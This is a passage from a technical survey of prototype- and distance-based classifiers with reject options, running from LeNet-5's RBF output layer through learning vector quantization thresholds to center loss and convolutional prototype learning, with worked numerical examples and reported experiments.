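Bounded features make it harder to reject unfamiliar inputs by distance. The distance from a code can never exceed √620, or about 25, however extreme the input. An input that drives all 84 features to their limits, with the same signs as a code, has a squared distance of 43 from that code. The argument that distances grow without bound along almost every ray applies to ReLU extractors but not to LeNet-5.

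### Two losses and a rubbish class

The simpler of LeNet-5's two losses is the average squared distance between each training image's features and the code of its class. It works while the codes stay fixed. If training can also move them, the loss can fall to zero with a network that can't tell the classes apart, because all the codes can become equal and the extractor can output that same vector for every image. This collapse differs from feature collapse, which can happen even when the prototypes are well separated. DUQ later kept its prototypes from collapsing by computing them as moving averages of the features instead of training them on the loss.

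The simple loss also takes no account of the wrong classes. For an image of class y, the second loss is

L = d_y + log(exp(−λ) + Σₖ exp(−dₖ)),

where λ is a positive constant. The first term pulls the features towards the right code, and the second pushes them away from codes that are close. If all ten codes collapsed together, L would be about log 10 = 2.3, the same as for blind guessing, so collapse no longer pays.

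To see what the constant does, rewrite the loss as L = −log p_y, with

pₖ = exp(−dₖ) / (exp(−λ) + Σⱼ exp(−dⱼ)).

These shares add up to less than one. The remainder, exp(−λ) divided by the same denominator, is the share of an additional class, which LeNet-5's designers called "rubbish". Habib Zadeh and colleagues point out that this makes λ a rejection threshold. The rubbish class has the largest share exactly when every squared distance dₖ exceeds λ, because exp(−λ) is then larger than every exp(−dₖ).

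With three classes and λ = 10, the shares are as follows.

| Squared distances | Share of the nearest class | Share of "rubbish" | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 30, 50 | 0.998 | 0.002 | accept |
| 10, 30, 50 | 0.500 | 0.500 | borderline |
| 14, 30, 50 | 0.018 | 0.982 | refuse |
| 9, 9, 50 | 0.422 for each of two | 0.155 | accept |

Without the constant, the nearest class in the third row would have a share of 0.9999999. The classifier accepts the last row even though it is ambiguous, because the constant only helps reject inputs that are far from every class. If 2σ² = 1, then exp(−dₖ) is the RBF kernel value and exp(−λ) is the threshold θ, so this is the familiar rule for kernel values.

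The constant also affects training. Without it, an image with squared distances of 14, 30 and 50 would have a loss of almost zero, and nothing would pull it closer to its code. With λ = 10, its loss is 4.0, and training pulls it closer until it is well inside the threshold. The strength of this pull is 1 − p_y, which is 0.98 at a squared distance of 14 and 0.002 at 4. The constant therefore brings features within a chosen distance of their code, as the rejection rule requires.

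### Why the softmax took over

Habib Zadeh and colleagues trace the move away from RBF output layers to Simard, Steinkraus and Platt, who in 2003 used a softmax with the usual cross-entropy loss in a similar network for handwriting recognition. It was slightly more accurate and trained faster. The RBF output layer then disappeared from deep learning, as far as Habib Zadeh and colleagues know.

In the distance layer, the codes had to match the shape of the squashing function to keep its units from saturating, and trainable prototypes needed a loss that kept them apart. LeNet-5's designers had also tuned these techniques to handwritten characters. The digit 7 has an obvious picture to use as its code, but a cat does not. A softmax layer starts from random weights and needs no such picture, though later methods fix their prototypes in advance, using geometry instead of drawings.

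A decade later, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) tried a variety of networks with quadratic units, including deep RBF networks. Every model that responded locally enough to resist deliberately misleading inputs had a high error on the training set. They described a trade-off in which models that are easy to optimize are also easy to mislead.

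### The revival of 2018

Habib Zadeh and colleagues replaced the squashing units with ReLUs, which do not saturate for positive inputs, and generalized the distance to

dₖ = ‖Aₖᵀf + bₖ‖ₚᵖ.

Each class k has a trained matrix Aₖ and a trained vector bₖ. The distance is a sum of squares when p = 2 and a sum of absolute values when p = 1. LeNet-5's layer is the case where p = 2, Aₖ is the identity matrix and bₖ = −cₖ.

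They borrowed their loss from metric learning, a field that trains distances so that similar items end up close together and dissimilar ones far apart. For an image of class y it is

L = d_y + Σ max(0, λ − dₖ), summed over the wrong classes k.

Suppose λ = 10, the right class is at distance 4 and two wrong classes are at 7 and 30. The loss is 4 + 3 + 0 = 7. Training pulls the right class closer and pushes the class at 7 away, each with a strength of 1, and ignores the class at 30. LeNet-5's loss on the same distances is only 0.05, and it pulls and pushes with a strength of about 0.05. It therefore changes the network little on this image, while the metric-learning loss keeps tightening the cluster. Both losses act directly on the distances, so the training signal does not vanish far from a prototype, whereas it would with a loss that depended on the kernel values.

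The soft version replaces max(0, λ − dₖ) with log(1 + exp(λ − dₖ)), which has no sharp corner. In the example the loss becomes 7.05. Habib Zadeh and colleagues derive class scores and a rubbish score from it, much as for LeNet-5, although these do not add up to one. The classifier refuses an input when

exp(−d)(1 + exp(λ − d)) < 1

for the smallest distance d. With λ = 10 this happens beyond d = 5.003, and for large λ the threshold is close to λ/2. The same constant therefore gives a radius of acceptance about half as large as in LeNet-5's rule, when one measures it in dₖ. In practice they chose the constant for the refusal rule separately, after training.

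They tested the layer on MNIST with a small extractor that has two convolutional layers and ten features. The same extractor with a softmax reached 99.06% accuracy. The table gives the accuracy without rejection. "Columns" is the number of columns in Aₖ, which is the number of feature combinations the distance uses.

| Distance | Metric-learning loss | Soft version | LeNet-5 loss |
|---|---|---|---|
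| Absolute values, identity matrix | 98.39% | 98.35% | 98.61% |
| Absolute values, 1 column | 99.21% | 99.21% | 98.17% |
| Absolute values, 2 columns | 99.22% | 99.23% | 98.93% |
| Absolute values, 5 columns | 99.18% | 99.20% | 98.80% |
| Squares, identity matrix | 98.46% | 98.35% | 97.18% |
| Squares, 1 column | 98.49% | 99.03% | 88.13% |
| Squares, 2 columns | 98.99% | 99.00% | 93.64% |
| Squares, 5 columns | 98.88% | 98.96% | 95.58% |

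The lead of 99.22% over 99.06% amounts to 16 of the 10,000 test images. With squares and one column, the metric-learning loss and its soft version differ by 54 images. Habib Zadeh and colleagues attribute differences of this kind to random initialization and the choice of settings. It is fair to conclude that a distance layer can match a softmax on MNIST. The weak results in the last column do not apply to LeNet-5, which had a larger extractor, hand-drawn codes and its other training techniques, and classified 99.05% of the same test digits correctly.

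The best rows in the table have a drawback for rejection. With ten features and two columns, dₖ depends on only two combinations of the features. The features can move without limit in the other eight directions without changing the distance, so the region the classifier accepts is an unbounded tube instead of a ball. Of the forms in the table, only the identity matrix guarantees a bounded region, and its best accuracy is 98.61%, about half a point below the softmax. Whether unfamiliar images fall far along such a tube depends on the extractor. The experiments did not test this, because they used only images of the ten digits. Habib Zadeh and colleagues proposed an additional loss term for training on unfamiliar images when they are available, but did not test it.

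### Adversarial inputs

Researchers have tested the reject option on adversarial inputs, which are altered slightly to mislead a classifier. One explanation for why this works is that a linear score adds up many small effects. If every pixel changes by ε in the worst direction, the score w·x moves by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. For an MNIST image of 784 pixels, with ε = 0.25 and an average absolute weight of 0.1, the score shifts by 19.6. An RBF unit scores high only near its center, so moving an input far enough in any direction lowers its score.

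Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had called RBF networks "naturally immune" based on one experiment. They attacked a shallow RBF network on raw MNIST pixels with the fast gradient sign method, which changes each pixel by ε = 0.25 in a single step, in the direction that raises the loss. The network was not immune in the ordinary sense, since it misclassified 55.4% of the altered images. But its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on unaltered images, so a confidence threshold would have rejected most of them. A deep network trained to withstand the attack misclassified only 17.9%, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 81.4%. The shallow network's low confidence on altered images came with poor generalization.

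The 2018 work tried to make a deep network reject unfamiliar inputs too. It ran four attacks with default settings on the first 100 MNIST test images, and set the rejection threshold so that accuracy on unaltered digits fell to 98% or 95%. The distance layer usually withstood the attacks better than the softmax, especially when the training images contained random noise. At the 95% setting with such noise, a repeated version of the gradient sign attack could make the distance-layer network assign each image to an average of 0.03 of the nine wrong digits, compared with 1.16 for the softmax network.

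Without the noise, the result is less clear. At the 98% setting, the same attack reached 3.93 wrong digits per image with the metric-learning loss and only 1.03 with the softmax. However, the successful changes to the images were 3.5 times as large with the metric-learning loss, so neither number alone shows which network is safer.

The results against attacks that did not target a particular digit probably overstate the method's robustness. These attacks tried to lower the score of the correct class and often produced an image that the network rejected, which counted as a successful defense. An attacker who knew about the reject option would keep changing the image until the network named a wrong digit. L-BFGS, a stronger attack, usually found an image that the network classified as the chosen wrong digit, though it often had to make the image visibly resemble that digit.

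The paper comes closest to testing unfamiliar images when it starts the same attack from pure noise. For the network trained with the metric-learning loss but without noise, a typical change of 0.04 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, turned noise into an image the network accepted as a digit. Training with noise raised the required change to 0.089. The softmax networks needed 0.019 and 0.010. The distance layer is harder to fool from noise, but some images that are plainly not digits still fall within its threshold.

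Later work tested RBF units against stronger attacks, mostly outside the output layer. *Neural Networks with Structural Resistance to Adversarial Attacks* (2018) builds networks from a variant of RBF units and trains them with artificial derivatives in place of the true ones for the exponential and the maximum. Robustness tests need care here, because where true derivatives are too small to train a network, an attack that follows them may also stall, making the network look robust when it is not. This problem is usually called gradient masking.

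Taghanaki, Abhishek and colleagues (2019) tested for gradient masking in *A Kernelized Manifold Mapping to Diminish the Effect of Adversarial Perturbations*. They added trained RBF units to the layers of a convolutional network and attacked it both with and without gradients. Under the strongest gradient attack on MNIST, the network with RBF units had an accuracy of 64.25%, compared with less than 1% for the plain network. Under a gradient-free attack, the accuracies were 70.9% and 32.0%. Gradient masking alone is therefore unlikely to explain the improvement, although the strongest gradient attack took only ten steps.

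On chest X-rays, their network kept an accuracy of 63% to 65% under attack, while the plain network's accuracy fell to zero. The test set had 93 X-rays with a disease and 107 without, so answering "no disease" every time would have scored 53.5%. The network keeps its ordinary features alongside the RBF ones and ends in a softmax, so it cannot reject an X-ray.

*Approximate Manifold Defense Against Multiple Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) tests its defense against attacks designed after the defense was complete and with full knowledge of it. Its strongest network, which combines RBF filters with a layer that reconstructs the image, stayed highly accurate when attacks changed each pixel by up to 0.3 on MNIST and 0.031 on CIFAR-10. This is better evidence than the 2018 tests provide, but it concerns filters that process the image, not a threshold on the distance to a class prototype.

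## Learning vector quantization and the thresholds at which it rejects

Moody and Darken's clustering placed the centers of an RBF network without using the labels. Learning vector quantization (LVQ), invented by Teuvo Kohonen, gives each prototype a class and uses the training labels to move it. A new input gets the class of its nearest prototype, however far away it is, so rejecting an input requires an additional score and a threshold.

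### Attraction and repulsion

Kohonen, Kangas and colleagues (1992), in *LVQ_PAK*, the manual of a free software package, describe the basic version, LVQ1. For each training example x, only the nearest prototype w moves. It moves towards x if the two belong to the same class, and away from x otherwise:

w ← w ± α(x − w).

The learning rate α should start below 0.1 and can shrink during training. If α = 0.05 and the example is at 8, a prototype at 10 moves to 9.9 if the classes match and to 10.1 if they don't. LVQ does not learn features, so the manual advises users to extract suitable ones from raw pixels or sound first.

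A later version, LVQ2.1, updates the two prototypes nearest to x together when only one of them has the right class and x lies in a window around the midpoint between them. For prototypes at 0 and 10 and a relative window width of 0.2, the window runs from 4 to 6. The update shifts the class boundary directly, but it also tends to push the prototypes apart. Suppose an example at 4.5 belongs to the class of the prototype at 0. With α = 0.05, that prototype moves 0.225 towards the example, while the wrong one, which is farther away, moves 0.275 away from it. The gap grows from 10 to 10.05. Because most examples are nearer to the prototype of their own class, the gap keeps growing, and Kohonen and colleagues recommend LVQ2.1 only for short runs with a small learning rate. A prototype that has drifted away from its class is also a poor reference point for deciding whether an input is unfamiliar.

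### Generalized LVQ and its variants

Sato and Yamada, in *Generalized Learning Vector Quantization*, fixed this by deriving the updates from a cost. Let d₊ be the squared distance from x to the nearest prototype of the right class, and d₋ the squared distance to the nearest prototype of any other class. The cost of the example is an increasing function of

μ = (d₊ − d₋) / (d₊ + d₋),

which lies between −1 and 1 and is negative when the classification is correct. Gradient descent on μ still attracts one prototype and repels the other, but the division changes their relative strength. In the example at 4.5, the right prototype now moves 1.22 times as far as the wrong one, whereas under LVQ2.1 it moved only 0.82 times as far. In Sato and Yamada's experiments the prototypes stopped drifting apart.

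Sato and Yamada tested generalized LVQ on 500 printed Chinese characters in 13 fonts, with one prototype per character. Using the class averages as prototypes gave an error rate of 0.23%, LVQ2.1 gave 0.11%, and generalized LVQ gave 0.05%, or about 3 of the 6,500 test characters. They also noted that μ can be used for rejection. Rejecting every character with μ of −0.02 or more, about five characters (0.08%), removed all the errors. They seem to have picked this threshold after seeing the test results, so it would probably do less well on new characters.

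Squared distance treats all features alike. Schneider, Biehl and Hammer, in *Adaptive relevance matrices in learning vector quantization*, replaced it with

d = (x − w)ᵀΛ(x − w),

and trained the matrix Λ together with the prototypes. This is generalized matrix LVQ. A further variant has a separate matrix for each prototype. The matrix improves classification by playing down features that do not help separate the classes, but this can hide unfamiliar inputs. If Λ gives a feature a weight of 0.0001, an input 100 units from the prototype in that feature has a squared distance of only 1. Schneider, Bunte and colleagues (2010), in *Regularization in Matrix Relevance Learning*, observed that learned distances tend to become too simple during training, and they added a term to counteract this.

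Robust soft LVQ treats each prototype as the center of a Gaussian distribution and computes the probability that x came from each class. With one prototype per class, equal widths and equal priors, these probabilities are a softmax over squared distances, so the probability of one class approaches 1 far from the data.

### Chow's rule

*On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) gives the standard rejection rule for class probabilities, which is to reject x if the probability of the most likely class is below a threshold T. Suppose an error has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of c. Naming a class that has probability p has an expected loss of 1 − p, so rejecting is better when p < 1 − c, which gives T = 1 − c. If a wrong diagnosis is 50 times as bad as a second opinion, then c is 0.02 and the threshold is 0.98. No other rule makes fewer errors while rejecting the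 same share of inputs.

When the probabilities are exact, one can work out the error rate from the rejection rates alone, without labels. About a fifth of the inputs that the classifier newly rejects as the threshold rises from 0.80 to 0.81 would have been errors, and adding up such contributions gives the error rate.

People often can't assign a numerical penalty to a rejection. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2023) covers two alternatives that don't require one. A user can set the highest acceptable error rate and reject as few inputs as possible, or set the share of inputs to accept and minimize the errors among them.

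Chow's rule rejects ambiguous inputs. It assumes that the class probabilities are correct everywhere, including in regions without training data, where a classifier has no basis for estimating them.

### Relative similarity

The most direct score for novelty is the distance to the nearest prototype. It ignores ambiguity unless ambiguous inputs also happen to be far away. A score called relative similarity responds to both. It is the cost term of generalized LVQ with its sign reversed,

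s = (d₋ − d₊) / (d₋ + d₊),

except that d₊ now refers to the nearest prototype of all, since the right class is unknown, and d₋ to the nearest prototype of a different class. The score is 1 on a prototype and 0 on the boundary between two classes.

The table compares the scores for prototypes at 0 and 10. The probabilities come from robust soft LVQ with a length scale of 5.

| Input | Squared distances | Distance to nearest prototype | Relative similarity | Estimated class probability |
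|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 and 100 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 16 and 36 | 4 | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 25 and 25 | 5 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| −5 | 25 and 225 | 5 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| −20 | 400 and 900 | 20 | 0.38 | 0.99995 |
| −1000 | 1,000,000 and 1,020,100 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 1.00 |

The plain distance is the same for the ambiguous input at 5 and the input at −5, which is clearly on the first prototype's side. The estimated probability is low for the ambiguous inputs but not for the distant ones, whereas relative similarity is low for both. As an input moves away, the difference between the squared distances grows in proportion to its distance, but their sum grows with the square of that distance, so the ratio of the difference to the sum shrinks towards zero.

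It shrinks slowly, however. The exact region that a threshold accepts appears in Brinkrolf, Vaquet and colleagues (2024), in *Causes of Rejects in Prototype-based Classification*. For two prototypes a distance D apart and a threshold θ, the region around each prototype is a ball with radius

r = D√(1 − θ²) / 2θ.

The ball extends farther from the prototype on the side away from the other class. With θ = 0.8 and D = 10, the radius is 3.75, and the classifier accepts inputs from −5 to 2.5 as members of the first class. Lowering θ to 0.01 widens this range to about −995 to 4.97.

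The radius depends on the distance to the other class, not on how spread out the class is. If the second prototype were at 1,000 instead of 10, the same threshold of 0.8 would accept inputs from −500 to 250, even if every training example of the first class lay between −1 and 1. An RBF kernel avoids this because its length scale is a separate setting. In the earlier example with cats, trucks and airplanes, the chest X-ray had a kernel value of 0.0001, but its relative similarity is 0.53, so a threshold of 0.5 would accept it as a cat. The dog whose features lay almost on the cat prototype has a relative similarity of 0.99, so this score does not help with feature collapse either.

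One can also turn relative similarity into probabilities. *Explaining Reject Options of Learning Vector Quantization Classifiers* (Artelt, Brinkrolf and colleagues, 2022) uses a method that trains a separate LVQ model for every pair of classes, or 45 models for ten classes. The method fits an S-shaped curve to each model's relative similarities and combines the pairwise probabilities. If each curve gives a probability of one half at a similarity of zero, an input very far from all prototypes gets the same probability for every class. The method can then reject distant inputs, unlike robust soft LVQ.

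### Tests of the scores

An accuracy-reject curve shows how well a score picks out errors. It plots accuracy on the accepted inputs against the share accepted as the threshold rises. For example, a classifier might get 90 of 100 inputs right. If it rejects ten inputs, including six it got wrong, its accuracy on the rest is 86 out of 90, or 95.6%. Rejecting ten inputs at random would leave its accuracy at about 90%.

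In *Rejection Strategies for Learning Vector Quantization*, Fischer, Hammer and Wersing (2014) drew such curves for several scores on one artificial and four real datasets, with one prototype per class. Relative similarity and the distance to the class boundary gave similar curves in most cases. On the artificial data, where the true probabilities were known, both came close to Chow's rule with generalized LVQ. Combining the boundary distance with the distance to the nearest prototype was nearly always best, but it needed two thresholds, which Fischer and colleagues found by exhaustive search.

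The plain distance to the nearest prototype did poorly on every dataset. Fischer and colleagues suggest that the data contained fewer outliers than ambiguous points. All the test inputs belonged to known classes, so Fischer and colleagues' curves measure how well a score finds misclassified inputs. They do not show that plain distance is bad at detecting inputs from new classes, where one would expect it to do best.

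### One threshold or one per prototype

A single threshold works well only if a given score means the same thing everywhere. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, showed that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the probabilities are estimates with errors. If the estimates are too high for one class and too low for another, the first class needs a higher threshold than the second. For any rejection rate, they proved, some set of class thresholds is at least as accurate as a single one. (This is easy to believe, since the class thresholds may all be equal.)

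They tested this on 5,820 pixels from optical and radar remote-sensing images of English farmland, with five agricultural classes. Class thresholds gave higher accuracy at every rejection rate up to 20%, for both a nearest-neighbor classifier and a neural network. But they chose the thresholds on the same test pixels, which favors the method with more thresholds to adjust.

In *Optimum Reject Options for Prototype-based Classification*, Fischer, Hammer and Wersing (2015) gave each LVQ prototype its own threshold, which applies to all inputs nearest to that prototype. To show why this can help, they built an artificial dataset, the pearl necklace, with five clusters that lie in a row and differ greatly in width. The second cluster is centered at 44 with a standard deviation of 20, and the third is centered at 85 with a standard deviation of 0.5. With prototypes at the cluster centers, a typical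 member of the second cluster at 64 has a relative similarity of 0.05, while an unusual member of the third at 86 has 0.99. A single threshold strict enough to reject unusual members of the narrow cluster would also reject most of the wide one.

To find the best thresholds, one sorts the labeled examples nearest to each prototype by score. Raising that prototype's threshold rejects them one after another. Rejecting an error is a gain and rejecting a correct classification is a loss, so for each prototype one can tabulate how many errors the threshold rejects at each number of losses. Fischer and colleagues give this example with three prototypes.

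| Correct classifications rejected | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors rejected, prototype 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Errors rejected, prototype 2 | 2 | 3 | 6 | – |
| Errors rejected, prototype 3 | 1 | 2 | 10 | 20 |

Suppose the classifier may reject three correct classifications in total. Allowing one such loss at each prototype removes 4 + 3 + 2 = 9 errors, but allowing all three at the third removes 3 + 2 + 20 = 25, because the first two prototypes still remove 3 and 2 errors without any losses. With many prototypes there are too many combinations to try. Dynamic programming avoids this by adding one prototype at a time and keeping only the best result for each total number of losses. If six losses are allowed, for instance, the best result for the first two prototypes with three losses is 9 + 2 = 11 errors removed. Using the other three losses at the third prototype removes 20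 more, for a total of 31, the best possible.

The time this takes grows with the square of the number of examples. A faster greedy method repeatedly raises whichever threshold brings the largest immediate gain. In the example it removes only 30 errors with six losses, because it has already used two losses on the second prototype that would have been better used on the first. On real data the two methods gave almost the same curves, with slight differences on two datasets, mostly where the classifier rejected a large share of the inputs. Fischer and colleagues therefore used the greedy method in their other experiments.

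### Results with local thresholds

On the pearl necklace data, separate thresholds clearly improved robust soft LVQ and generalized matrix LVQ, though neither matched Chow's rule with the true probabilities. The variant with a matrix for each prototype matched Chow's rule even with a single threshold, because each matrix already adjusts the distances to the width of its cluster. On two overlapping clusters, separate thresholds made no difference.

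The results on real data were similar, and separate thresholds helped the simpler models most. On 2,310 image patches in seven classes, LVQ with a matrix for each prototype was 95% accurate, and rejecting 10% of the patches raised this by three percentage points. A support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that stores the training examples near the class boundary, reached 97% without rejection. On 215 spectra of meat samples, generalized matrix LVQ rose from 92% to 94% when it rejected 10%. On photographs of twenty objects, it reached 100% after rejecting less than 10% of them, or less than 2% with a matrix for each prototype.

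Fischer and colleagues also used 147 urine samples from patients with adrenal tumors, 102 benign and 45 malignant. Separate thresholds helped only when the classifier rejected more than 10% of the samples, and its curve was then comparable to that of an SVM. The classifier stored only two prototypes, so a doctor could inspect the typical hormone profile behind each decision, while the SVM stored an average of 31 training samples. Each split had only about 15 test samples, so one error changes the accuracy by almost seven percentage points. Averaging over 1,000 random splits reduces this noise, but every split draws on the same 147 samples.

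In these experiments, researchers add the reject option to a trained classifier. *A Probabilistic Classifier Model with Adaptive Rejection Option* (Fischer and Villmann, 2016) instead proposes a model that adapts its reject option. Training deep networks with prototype losses also changes the features.

### Explaining a rejection

Relative similarity is 0.38 at both 4 and −20, although the first input is ambiguous and the second is unfamiliar. Brinkrolf and colleagues distinguish them by position. They draw a double cone with its tips at the two prototypes and its widest part on the class boundary. There it is as wide as the balls of accepted inputs. A rejected input inside the cone is a borderline case, and any other rejected input is an outlier. For prototypes at (0, 0) and (10, 0) and a threshold of 0.8, the cone has a radius of 3.75 at the boundary. The input (5, 3) is a borderline case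 and (5, 6) is an outlier, although both have a relative similarity of zero.

They tested this by altering adrenal samples that the classifier had accepted. Mixing a benign and a malignant sample in roughly equal parts produced a borderline case 76% to 82% of the time and an outlier less than 0.2% of the time. Adding strong noise, with a standard deviation of 5, to five of the 32 measurements produced an outlier 61% of the time and a borderline case 7% of the time.

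The classifier still accepted about a third of the heavily corrupted samples. When the noise affected only one measurement, it accepted 71%. The learned matrix is a likely cause. Brinkrolf and colleagues found that whether noise in a measurement led to rejection depended on the weight the matrix gave that measurement. Without the matrix, noise in any measurement was likely to produce an outlier. The classifier can therefore miss a faulty reading if the measurement does not help distinguish benign from malignant tumors, even when the reading shows that something went wrong in the laboratory.

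Artelt and colleagues explain a rejection by finding the smallest change that would make the classifier accept the input. In the example with prototypes at 0 and 10 and a threshold of 0.8, an input at −20 would have to rise by 15, to −5. With several features, the method minimizes the sum of the absolute changes so that it alters few features. On breast cancer data with 30 features, it changed an average of 12.7 features when rejection was based on relative similarity and 4.2 when it was based on the distance to the class boundary. Using the nearest accepted training example as the explanation changed all 30.

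To test whether the explanations identify the real cause, Artelt and colleagues added noise to a random 30% of the features and explained the resulting rejections. With relative similarity, the explanations included 96% to 100% of the relevant noisy features, depending on the dataset. With the boundary distance, they included only 45% to 72%, so a short explanation can leave out much of the cause. This measure does not penalize naming too many features, and pointing to a training example scores 100% because it changes almost every feature. Artelt and colleagues did not test whether the explanations help people. *Model Agnostic Local Explanations of Reject* (Artelt, Visser and Hammer, 2022) extended the idea to classifiers of any type.

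### Changing data and error guarantees

LVQ suits data that arrive over time, because each example moves only one or two prototypes. Fischer and colleagues proposed adding new prototypes where scores are low, and *Rejection and Online Learning with Prototype-based Classifiers in Adaptive Metrical Spaces* (Fischer, 2016) studied rejection together with learning from such data. But adding a prototype changes the relative similarity of inputs around the existing ones, so thresholds chosen for the old prototypes may no longer be suitable. In the example with prototypes at 0 and 10 and a threshold of 0.8, the accepted range around 0 runs from −5 to 2.5. Adding a new class at −10 would shrink it to between −2.5 and 2.5 at the same threshold. An input's kernel value for the class at 0 would stay the same as long as that class's prototype and length scale did.

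None of these thresholds guarantees a particular error rate. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) derives such guarantees for two-class problems using conformal prediction, which compares each new input with labeled examples held back from training. A prototype classifier could treat a class as possible if at least 5 of 99 held-back examples were as far from their own class's prototype as the new input is from the prototype of the class being tested. This rule excludes the true class at most 5% of the time. The classifier answers only when exactly one class remains. It rejects the input as ambiguous if both remain and as unfamiliar if neither does.

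The error rate among accepted inputs, those with exactly one class left, can differ from 5%. Suppose one class remains for 80% of inputs, both for 19% and neither for 1%. The true class is missing for at most 5% of all inputs. That includes the 1% with no class left, so at most 4% of all inputs get a wrong answer, which is 5% of the accepted inputs. If only 40% of inputs had exactly one class left and 1% still had none, the bound would be 10% of the accepted inputs.

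The guarantee holds only if new inputs come from the same source as the held-back examples. It does not limit errors on inputs from a new class, or from familiar classes that no longer look the way they did in those examples.

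## Training features to gather around learned class prototypes

Learning vector quantization moves prototypes through a feature space designed beforehand. A deep network can also change the features, so training can pull the examples of a class together around a prototype. From 2016 on, several groups proposed losses that do this, partly so that networks could reject classes they had never seen. These losses make classes more compact, but whether they improve rejection is less clear, because ordinary softmax classifiers with better training have since matched them on the usual tests.

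### Open-set recognition and open-space risk

Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues formally defined the problem in *Toward Open Set Recognition* (2013). Unlike a closed-set test, an open-set test includes classes absent from training, and the classifier has to label inputs from those classes "unknown" while still naming the known classes correctly. Training on "everything else" as one more class is rarely enough, because nobody can collect a good sample of everything else that might turn up.

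They measure how open a test is by

openness = 1 − √(2 × training classes / (test classes + target classes)),

where the target classes are the ones to recognize. A common test trains on six classes of CIFAR-10 and adds the other four at test time, which gives 1 − √(12/16), or 13%. Another trains on 20 classes of TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, and tests on all 200. Its openness is 57%.

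Open space is the part of the feature space far from all training examples, where a classifier has no good basis for naming a class. The open-space risk of a class is the share of its accepted region that lies in open space:

open-space risk = (volume of open space accepted as the class) / (total volume accepted as the class).

Suppose a class has training examples between −1 and 1 on a line that runs from −100 to 100, and everything more than one unit away from them counts as open space. A linear classifier that accepts every point below 5 accepts a length of 105, of which 101 is open space, so its risk is 0.96. A classifier that accepts points within 2.5 of a prototype at 0 accepts a length of 5, of which 1 is open space, so its risk is 0.2. As the line gets longer, the linear classifier's risk approaches 1, while the prototype classifier's risk stays at 0.2.

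Scheirer and colleagues define open-set recognition as minimizing a weighted sum of this risk and the errors on the training data. Their classifier starts from a linear support vector machine, which accepts everything on one side of a plane, and adds a second plane so that it accepts only the slab between the two. This slab is still unbounded in most directions, whereas a ball around a prototype is bounded in every direction.

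This definition measures volume in feature space. When a network learns the features, a small ball in that space can correspond to a very wide range of images, as with the dog that the network mapped to the cat prototype. A low open-space risk in feature space therefore doesn't rule out feature collapse.

### Why separating the classes is not enough

A softmax classifier needs its classes to be separable, meaning that flat boundaries can divide them. Suppose the features of class A lie between (1, 0) and (10, 0) and those of class B between (0, 1) and (0, 10). A diagonal line through the origin separates them. But the nearest members of the two classes are only 1.4 apart, while two members of the same class can be 9 apart.

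To reject by distance, we might place a prototype at the average of each class, (5.5, 0) and (0, 5.5). We then need a radius of 4.5 to accept every training example. The point (2.75, 2.75) is 3.9 from both prototypes, so the classifier accepts it, although no training example is close to it. If each class lay within 0.5 of its average, a radius of 0.5 would accept every training example and reject this point.

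Softmax training does little to shrink the classes in this way. Moving a feature outward from (5, 0) to (10, 0) even lowers the loss, because it widens the gap between the scores. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2016) showed this in *A Discriminative Feature Learning Approach for Deep Face Recognition* with a digit classifier that had only two features, so that they could plot them. The ten digits were separable, but the features for each digit were widely spread out.

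### Center loss

Wen and colleagues kept the softmax and added a penalty on the distance between each example's features and a center for its class:

L = L_softmax + (λ/2) Σᵢ ‖fᵢ − c_yᵢ‖².

Here fᵢ is the feature vector of example i, yᵢ is its class, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The softmax term pushes the classes apart, and the second term, the center loss, pulls each example towards the center of its class with a force proportional to its distance from that center.

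Ideally each center would be the average feature vector of its class. But the features change at every training step, and recomputing the averages over the whole training set each time would take far too long. The method instead nudges the centers using the current batch, the small group of examples that the network processes in one step. If the batch contains nⱼ examples of class j, the update is

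cⱼ ← cⱼ − α · Σ(cⱼ − fᵢ) / (1 + nⱼ),

where the sum runs over those examples and α lies between 0 and 1. Suppose a center is at 0, α is 0.5, and the batch has three examples of the class at 4, 6 and 8. The sum is −18, and dividing by 4 gives −4.5, so the center moves to 2.25, less than half of the way to their average of 6. If the batch held only the example at 8, the center would move to 2. This damping limits the harm that a mislabeled example can do. If the class is absent from the batch, its center stays where it is. (DUQ updates its centroids in a similar way, with moving averages.)

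The softmax term is essential because, with the center loss alone, all features and centers can shrink to zero. LeNet-5's simpler loss allows the same kind of collapse when its codes can move. Early in training, each center is only the average of nearly random features, so the 2017 version of the method in *Learning Deep Convolutional Embeddings for Face Representation* trains with the softmax alone for a while before adding the center loss.

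Face recognition is an open-set problem in the sense that the people in the test are not in the training set. Wen and colleagues trained on 490,000 photographs of 17,189 people and tested on MegaFace, where the network has to find another photograph of the same person among a million photographs of others. The correct photograph came first 41.9% of the time with the softmax alone, 57.2% with the contrastive loss, which compares pairs of images, and 65.2% with the center loss. In a second test, the network judged whether two photographs showed the same person, with a threshold that let through one wrong pair in a million. It accepted 41.3% of the correct pairs with the softmax alone and 76.5% with the center loss.

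The score in these tests was the cosine similarity of two face vectors, which compares their directions, so the centers were not used after training. The results show that the features of each new person's photographs also end up close together. Rejecting a new person would require those features to lie far from every stored center, which these tests did not measure.

### Convolutional prototype learning

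Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Classification with Convolutional Prototype Learning*, removed the linear output layer altogether. Their network assigns an input to the class of its nearest prototype, and gradient descent trains the prototypes together with the feature extractor. With one prototype mₖ per class, the probability of class k is

pₖ = exp(−γ‖f − mₖ‖²) / Σⱼ exp(−γ‖f − mⱼ‖²),

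where γ sets how sharply the probability depends on distance. The loss is −log p_y for the correct class y, which they call distance-based cross-entropy. If a class has several prototypes, their probabilities add up.

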